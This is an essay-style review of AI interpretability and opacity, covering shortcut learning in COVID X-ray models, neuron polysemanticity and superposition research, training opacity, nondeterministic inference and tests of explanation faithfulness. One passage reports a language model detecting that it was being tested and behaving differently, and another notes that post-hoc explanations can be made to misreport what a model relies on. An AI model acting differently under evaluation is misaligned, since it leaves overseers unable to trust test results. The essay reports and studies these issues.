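Doboszewski and Elder think the first three are enough to monitor known black holes at a resolution already achieved. The fourth is needed when a method goes beyond that.

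Supporters of relying on tested performance take encouragement from a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails, which were then used to train an opaque classifier. The classifier found 2,487 more in the full archive, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nearly a third of its finds went unconfirmed, but the experts could catch these by looking at the images.

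A project in cosmology shows how the first condition can fail. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter the universe contains, and it could do so to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But a model trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and the network's opacity made it hard to say why.

Doboszewski and Elder are also wary of PRIMO, a machine learning method that produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. By training on 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, it learned which fine details usually accompany coarser ones. No independent method can check details finer than the telescopes can resolve, so Doboszewski and Elder don't consider those details reliable.

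No simulation of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, matches all 11 properties that the collaboration uses as tests, so the simulations are in doubt. The physics, the measurements or the numerical calculations could be wrong, and astronomers can't yet tell which.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that an opaque machine learning method can be reliable, and that astronomers have little reason to demand interpretable ones if the conditions hold. They worry most about the opacity of the physical simulations, which they want researchers to make more transparent. The tests showed that the simulations were flawed but not what to fix. They also point out that a biased image of a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone, whereas a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a sentence.

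### Errors that a test can miss

Creel accepts that a system's track record matters but thinks it is not enough. Software can produce artifacts, which are results or behaviour that its designers neither expected nor wanted. Often the result can only be obtained by computation, so there is nothing independent to compare it with. Someone with access to the process can at least look for the fault there. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, once the software has discarded a particle collision, nobody can check whether it was worth keeping. Physicists could save a random sample of the discarded collisions, but it would probably not include a very rare kind of event.

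Even when the right answers are known, a model can reach them by a shortcut, a pattern that works in the available data but for the wrong reason. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Using explanation methods, they found that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and the networks failed when tested in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues blame how researchers had gathered the training images, a method they describe as nearly ideal for learning shortcuts.

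Such a drop can be large. Suppose all the infected patients in a dataset come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A model that only recognizes the hospital, perhaps from the contrast of its images, will be 100% accurate on test images held back from that dataset. At a third hospital where all the images have similar contrast, the model will give every patient the same answer. If half of the patients there are infected, its accuracy will be 50%, the same as random guessing.

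Researchers often did not test their models on independent data, which would have exposed this. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered 23 studies of COVID-19 detection in medical images. All of them tested their models on data from the original source, but only seven also used an independent dataset. Of the 11 studies of chest X-rays, only one did so.

### When wider testing helps

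A reliabilist can answer that the X-ray models were never reliable, and that testing in other hospitals proved it. This is a fair reply, and such testing is often practical because hospitals can exchange images and doctors can confirm infections with a laboratory test that doesn't depend on the model.

Researchers can also test the data for shortcuts before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one suspect property, such as image sharpness. If a classifier can separate infected from healthy patients by that property, a diagnostic model could do the same. The method detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

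But someone has to think of the suspect property first. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, observes that shortcuts are hard for scientists to anticipate because the patterns a model uses often don't correspond to any human concept. Testing the model at a second hospital doesn't guarantee that a shortcut will be found either. If both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients with a portable machine, a model that recognizes the machine will pass at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that success on outside data does not prove that a model is responding to the disease.

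Rare errors set another limit. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n test cases drawn at random from the cases it will meet in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 correct answers, the error rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 mistakes in a million uses. That may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for chemotherapy doses. Durán acknowledges Humphreys's related point that errors too rare to affect the statistics can still be serious. If the test cases differ from those in use, as with the X-rays, the formula gives no assurance.

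Sometimes nobody learns whether an algorithm's prediction was right. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its records can't show how many good customers it turned away. The bank could estimate that number, at some cost, by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. A court couldn't reasonably test a risk score this way, because it would have to release dangerous prisoners at random.

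Testing a language model can change its behaviour, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested. More tests of the same kind would have given the same misleading result, but altering the model's activations exposed the problem.

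## Are neural networks opaque by nature?

The case for relying on test results is stronger if nobody can ever follow a neural network's steps. Burrell attributed one kind of opacity to machine learning itself. But in 2026 several research groups concluded that neurons had looked meaningless largely because earlier studies had examined them in the wrong way. If these groups are right, much of the difficulty in understanding networks came from the methods used to study them.

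People who consider networks unreadable usually point to their size, how their parts interact, and how concepts are spread over many neurons. Some add that networks store more concepts than they have neurons.

### Size and interaction

Size alone makes a model tedious to read, but not necessarily hard to understand. If a score added up points for a million items, each item would still add the same number of points regardless of the others. A neural network is harder to understand because the effect of one part depends on what the others are doing.

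For a given input, every ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once a reader knows which neurons are on, the rest is a plain weighted sum. For the customer with two changed address records, both neurons of Network A are on, and its formula simplifies to

(x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2

When only the first neuron is on, the formula is x1 + x2, and when both are off, it is 0. Network A therefore consists of three simple formulas and a rule for choosing between them. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. Many of these patterns never occur (Network A has three of the four possible), but a large network still has far too many to list.

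Interaction is therefore less of an obstacle to explaining one output than to explaining all of them. Attribution graphs rely on this, so each graph covers only one prompt.

### One concept across several neurons

People can read a network part by part only if its parts mean something. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites discouraging examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

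The paper explains such polysemantic neurons with a basic fact of linear algebra. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point, and those coordinates depend on the choice of axes. The individual neurons are only one possible set of axes, and the network's concepts may lie along others.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents dogs as (1, 1) and rain as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, so it seems to represent two unrelated concepts. The concepts can still be fully separated, because half the sum of the two activations gives the amount of "dog" and half their difference gives the amount of "rain". A researcher who looked along the diagonals instead of at single neurons would find one concept on each.

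ReLU sets negative values to zero, which can distort concepts spread across several neurons. If two neurons represent a dog as (1, 1) and rain as (1, −1), ReLU turns rain into (1, 0), which is half dog and half rain. This favors representing each concept with a single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this pressure and an opposing one, which arises when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons.

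### Superposition

A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit three features into it by placing them 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1 at (1, 0)
- feature 2 at (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 at (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adds the products. If only feature 1 is active, the activations are (1, 0). The reading is then 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero.

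| Active features | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature occurs alone, the network recovers it perfectly. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, it recovers none. This trade-off is worthwhile if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 2% of the texts that contain a given feature also contain another. A network with thousands of dimensions instead of two can fit in far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference is weaker.

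Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. Unlike with dogs and rain, choosing new axes doesn't help, because there are three features and only two axes. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing the two ideas. Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons directly, while superposition is only one hypothesis about their cause.

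The difference matters for transparency. If superposition is the main cause, concepts share neurons almost arbitrarily, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. They trained sparse autoencoders to do this.

### The scores of 2023

Studies from 2023 seemed to confirm that neurons were unreadable. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

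In the same year, an OpenAI project had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) each accounted for more than half of the variation in its neuron's activations. But these were small models by later standards, and a low score could mean either that the neuron had no clear function or that the explanation was bad.

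### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues concluded that neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as learned features do, after making two changes to the usual method. Earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP, in which the layer has already mixed its neurons' activations. The team used the activations before the mixing, and the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. They also estimated each neuron's influence with a better method, which needs only one backward pass.

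Their main test was grammar. The language model Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

To measure m(circuit), the team held every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation. To measure m(nothing), it held all the neurons at their averages. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 for nothing, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, holding only the circuit's neurons at their averages and checking whether the preference for the right verb disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at different tokens separately, passed both tests almost perfectly.

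The team then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its program identified 257 influential neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer as expected for every group except states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

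Two different models and two different methods led to the same steps, so the steps are less likely to be an artifact of either method. But this clear account covers only 23 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A new reading of the old examples

Cammarata helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was a mistake. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, was connected to a set of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car concept in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata has since checked, and no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit the two had published,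 and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

InceptionV1's last layer was another well-known problem, because people could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons for lack of room, in this image model. Superposition should have made the smallest versions the hardest to interpret. The result doesn't settle the matter for language models.

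For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate "poles":

| Share of poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

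This explanation is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to test, because someone looking for a link between two topics can usually find one. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many of a neuron's weak activations the researcher includes.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

Cammarata's colleagues put the claim to a harder test by using descriptions of neurons to predict their behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, instead of to one large MLP.

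The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at any one time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass through the network raised the loss on text by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8. Most of a neuron's influence came from the highest 3% and lowest 3% of its activations.

AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them in plain language. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

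- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation at each token from the description alone. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.
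- A model wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would be enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe, even if the neuron responded only to ski resorts. The other two tests are more demanding. Someone who has misunderstood what a neuron responds to will find it difficult to write a passage that activates it more strongly than any previous one. Tigges and colleagues still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

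Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Judged by its inputs alone, it is a textbook polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to unrelated concepts.

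Researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are spread across more neurons, and a researcher usually has to change many of them to make the model get a single fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them.

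### Where the neurons are less clean

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the consistency of the passages that activate a neuron. They found that neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features when they counted only the strongest activations, but noticeably less consistent when they included weaker ones.

Researchers matched the features of 13 published transcoders against the neurons of the original models. In the later layers of most of these models, around half or more of all feature activations came from features that were near-copies of a single neuron. The other features changed more when the researchers retrained the transcoder, so they may partly reflect the transcoder's training rather than the model.

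This supports reading neurons directly, but mainly in the second half of a model. Near-copies were rare in early layers, possibly because the neurons there are more polysemantic. The transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting specific pairs of words. For 75.6% of the pairs tested, the passage that most activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the right pair. For neurons, the figure was close to zero.

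Even if there is no superposition in the neurons, it may occur elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all add their results to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be at right angles to one another, so many neurons have to write to overlapping directions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where the interference would create too much noise. Linsefors adds that a parameter decomposition of one model found fewer active components than the model had neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would predict more.

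Not everyone accepts the new view. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still treats neurons as often polysemantic and favours looking for directions and curved shapes in the activations. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* argues that a basic unit must account accurately for the model's activity and stay clear when the text changes, and that neither neurons nor learned features do both.

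### More neurons per token in larger models

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, the study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and calculated how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose in all four families of dense models (those without experts).

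| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also suggests that some of the cleanness may come from the router rather than the neurons, because the router in a mixture-of-experts model sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead. The study does not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. That model also has a shared expert, which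 processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%.

This doesn't refute Cammarata's 90%, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for one token and each could still have a single clear function. But it does mean that a low percentage doesn't guarantee a short explanation.

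How well a description appears to work also depends on the texts used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the Goodfire descriptions would still be accurate on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. People most need to understand a model when it does something unexpected, and a description that works on ordinary web pages may not cover such cases.

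### Readable parts and a readable whole

A person would take more than two working years to spend one minute on each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 needs for a token. AI agents could label all the neurons once and reuse the labels, but the labels would not explain how the neurons work together. Even in Network A, a reader with perfect labels for both neurons would need the weight of −2 to know how they combine. A large model has billions of such weights, and which ones matter changes from one prompt to the next.

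Published work on whole networks is still modest. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (November 2025) found that research was limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found by one common method change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the task. Either the model uses different parts for the paraphrased prompts or the method is unstable. In both cases, a single circuit diagram does not show how the model performs the task in general.

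Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is the best counterexample to the idea that neural networks are opaque by nature, since Cammarata now claims to understand most of it from beginning to end. However, it only classifies images, and a chatbot does much more.

Clean neurons help someone with a limited question, such as why the model named Austin, but not someone who has to know every step. The 2026 results suggest that a network's own parts often provide the larger steps needed to answer such a limited question. That removes one argument for calling networks opaque by nature, but the difficulties with training, exact answers and repeating a run remain.

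### Opacity of training

Even someone who could read a finished network might not know why training produced it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity. Developers have the code, the data and all the settings, so secrecy is not the cause. But they often cannot predict, even roughly, what a change to the setup will do until they run the training.

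Stein and Raidl compare training with natural systems such as the weather and trace the problem to three properties. One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a simple rule from population biology:

x ← 4x(1 − x)

A small change in a starting value can greatly alter the result of a simple calculation. If a number x is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x), ten steps turn 0.51 into about 0.530 and 0.52 into about 0.996. Neural networks can also be sensitive to how developers draw their random initial weights. In a 2010 study, changing the spread of these weights altered the error on new data by up to 12%. In a 2015 study, the same network learned with one spread and failed to learn with another.

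The same two studies also proposed rules for choosing the spread, and developers still use them. Research has therefore reduced this part of learning opacity, at least somewhat.

Another property is feedback between weights. The step that gradient descent takes for one weight depends on the current values of the others, and each step changes the slopes for the rest. In Network A, for instance, the slope for the second neuron's bias is proportional to v, the weight on that neuron's output. The bias hardly moves while v is close to zero, and moves faster as v grows. With billions of weights, nobody has a useful formula for the whole process, so researchers have to run experiments and generalize from them.

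Training is also sensitive to the data and its order. Showing a network squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes during training affected how well it recognized new images. Koh and Liang, who introduced influence functions to machine learning, altered a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference. The retrained model classified 16 of 30 test images differently, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the data.

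Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a learning method without these properties would no longer be the same kind of method. Their examples show that training is hard to predict, which is a weaker claim. Researchers can still use checkpoints to study a training run afterwards. Stein and Raidl also suggest looking for coarser descriptions, as ecologists can describe the rise and fall of two populations without following every animal.

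### Questions with no efficient answer

Some questions about a network remain hard even when every neuron has a clear job. On inputs of 0 and 1, neurons can imitate the basic operations of logic:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

An engineer can therefore turn any formula made of these operations into a network that is easy to read part by part. Deciding whether any input makes the network output 1 is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Trying every input takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs. A method that was efficient in every case would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists consider false, though the question is still open.

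Answering an ordinary request for an explanation can require determining whether any input makes the network output a 1. When the network does not flag a customer, a counterfactual exists only if some other input produces a 1. An engineer can delete a neuron that passes the formula's result to the output without changing any answer only if no input produces a 1. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always find the nearest counterfactual or always tell whether a neuron matters.

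Counterfactuals are easy to find for a decision tree. A program checks each branch that ends in the other answer and counts how many of the customer's details would have to change to reach it. But some questions are hard even for readable models. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding the smallest set of details that settles a tree's prediction is NP-hard.

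*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves similar results about finding circuits. Many versions of the search are intractable, in some cases even if an approximate answer is good enough, but some more modest versions are tractable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites this work when it calls naive circuit discovery intractable.

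These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. Researchers also seldom need the smallest possible circuit. Testing a proposed circuit on 10,000 prompts takes only about 10,000 runs each of the circuit and the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is faithful on other prompts. *Certified Circuits* mentions a method that can prove a given circuit faithful for small changes to an input. The theorems are a bigger obstacle for an auditor who wants a guarantee that no prompt will trigger some hidden behaviour, since no efficient method can provide that for every network.

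### Same prompt, different answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even if the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. This happens because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1,000 and five 4s. If it starts with the 1,000, each sum of 1,004 rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 20 and then 1,020. If that total were one token's score, the software would choose a second token with a score of 1,010 in the first case but not in the second.

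Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but two tokens sometimes have scores so close that even a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The network then has a different input for the next token, and the two answers can become completely different.

The order of the additions depends on the hardware and on other users. Different types of chip may divide a long sum into different pieces. To save time, servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip divides the sum. A customer's answer may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service. Stein and Raidl note that rounding and implementation details also affect training runs.

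An investigator who reruns a disputed prompt may get a different answer, because the order in which the software adds numbers can change with the batch size. An attribution graph of the rerun would then describe a different calculation from the one in dispute. Engineers can largely prevent this with software that keeps the order fixed, though it is usually slower. They can also record which software and hardware handled each request.

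## Do explanations match what the model computed?

An investigator who repeats a disputed calculation exactly can still explain it wrongly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince readers, from faithful ones, which accurately describe how the model reached its output. The explanation "Only the card company's record had changed" is equally plausible for both fraud checks, but only Network B's calculation includes the step it describes.

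A developer could train a second program on human-written explanations, and it would learn to give convincing reasons whether or not the model had used them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences. A customer who gets a convincing explanation has no reason to ask for a better one, as they probably would if it were baffling.

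An explanation can be partly faithful, with the main step right and the details wrong. Any test of faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. If an explanation cites part of a network, researchers can change that part and check whether the output changes in the way the explanation implies. Asking readers whether the explanation makes sense does not meet this requirement.

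### Ways to test faithfulness

The most direct way to check an explanation is ablation, which means switching off the part of the model it identifies and seeing whether the output changes. The result can mislead, because the output may depend on a part that doesn't carry the information specific to the answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Holding 12 selected neurons at zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activations they had on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same whatever the question was, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

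Researchers can also replace a model's weights with random numbers and explain its output again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. An explanation that changes may still be useless. For example, a map that coloured every pixel according to the sum of the model's weights would change with the weights, but it wouldn't show how the model produced its output.

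A stricter test uses a model whose internal workings are already known. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the tool Tracr translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of more realistic transformers with known circuits. Researchers can compare what a method finds in these models with the known structure. But this comparison shows only whether the method locates the right parts, not whether it correctly describes what they do. A method that works on these models may also fail on a network whose structure nobody planned.

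### Gradient maps of random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the random-weight test to gradient maps. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output.

The plain gradient map changed, as it should, and so did the map from GradCAM, which calculates slopes for a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The maps from Guided Backprop, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network, did not change, no matter how many layers the team randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

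After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, a person could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to that of the original map. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the input photograph. The team concludes that people can't judge a map by looking at it.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which memorized more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. For one such network trained on handwritten digits, the Guided Backprop map still highlighted most of the digit, even though the network had not learned to recognize digits.

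*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the original test's results depend on which images it uses. On images built with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph of one bird, a good map and a mere outline would both show the bird, so the original test may have underestimated the method. The reply doesn't weaken the warning about judging maps by eye. The paper adds that for real models nobody knows what the correct map is.

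Other methods have similar trouble with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to the emotions in photographs of people. The paper reports that a probe trained on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were favourable. The probe can do this because a random network still passes on some information about the words it receives. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of random networks, and it recommends always running a method on a randomized copy of the network as a control. Controls can catch accidentally misleading explanations, but someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can also make post-hoc explanations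 misreport it without changing the model's predictions.

### What SHAP values cannot settle

A method can pass the random-weight test and still give its users the wrong idea. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a large group of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorem covers any method with two properties:

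- It is complete, which is another name for SHAP's local accuracy: the contributions add up to the difference from the baseline output.
- It is linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a lender's model has one input, the applicant's savings, and the baseline is an applicant with none. Here are the scores from two possible models:

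| Savings | Score from model C | Score from model D |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £8,000 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| £10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| £11,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

For an applicant with £10,000 in savings, both models give a score of 1, compared with 0 for the baseline. Because savings are the only input, completeness means their contribution must be 1 in both cases. The applicant can't tell from this number whether saving more would help, as it would under model C, or hurt, as under model D.

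The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. It requires a baseline that includes values some distance from the case, and a class of models varied enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are varied enough. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any contribution value, the class contains a model with both.

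Suppose someone uses the contribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input. Let p be their lowest chance of being right about any model whose output rises, and q their lowest chance for any model whose output falls. Then

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so using the contribution is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model ignores an input, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The criteria may have had no effect, but Shapley values alone can't establish that.

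Despite the theorem, SHAP values are still a valid way to divide the difference from the baseline among the inputs. All the standard methods work if the model is linear, and a plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. p and q also describe the worst case, and training might rarely produce a model like D.

The team therefore tested small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat random guessing on the images.

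Running the model many times is more reliable. Suppose that a change in an input never changes the output by more than the same amount, and an auditor wants to know whether moving the input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By the team's formula, n random trials detect this with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five trials are enough to reach 92%, and they never produce a false alarm. The team estimates that ten inputs at once would take about 20,000 trials, which is a lot for one question but practical if the model runs quickly.

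### One network, many circuits

Researchers who look inside a network have more evidence than its outputs alone, but they too can find several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits in one tiny XOR network. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They used activation patching to test whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried on the XOR network passed perfectly, and together they matched it in 159 different ways. Fewer than 2% of all the networks in the study had exactly one perfect match.

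How many algorithms match a network depends on how freely a researcher may translate the network's activations into an algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the translation is unrestricted. The paper also reports nearly perfect matches in experiments on networks with random weights. A close match therefore means little unless the translation is simple, such as a weighted sum of activations. Restricting the translation in this way is reasonable only if the network represents concepts in an equally simple way.

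Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) partly answer Méloux and colleagues in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied five Pythia language models on a copying task, in which the model should continue a text such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They ran an automatic circuit search with rare tokens, common tokens and several frequency ranges in between, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. The search had apparently chosen among interchangeable connections, so the differences between circuits probably don't mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

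To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that used different parts for two different rules, and the tests did tell them apart. They conclude that two different circuit diagrams may describe the same mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices an analyst has to make, reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. Copying a token is also a very simple task, so other tasks may leave more room for different mechanisms.

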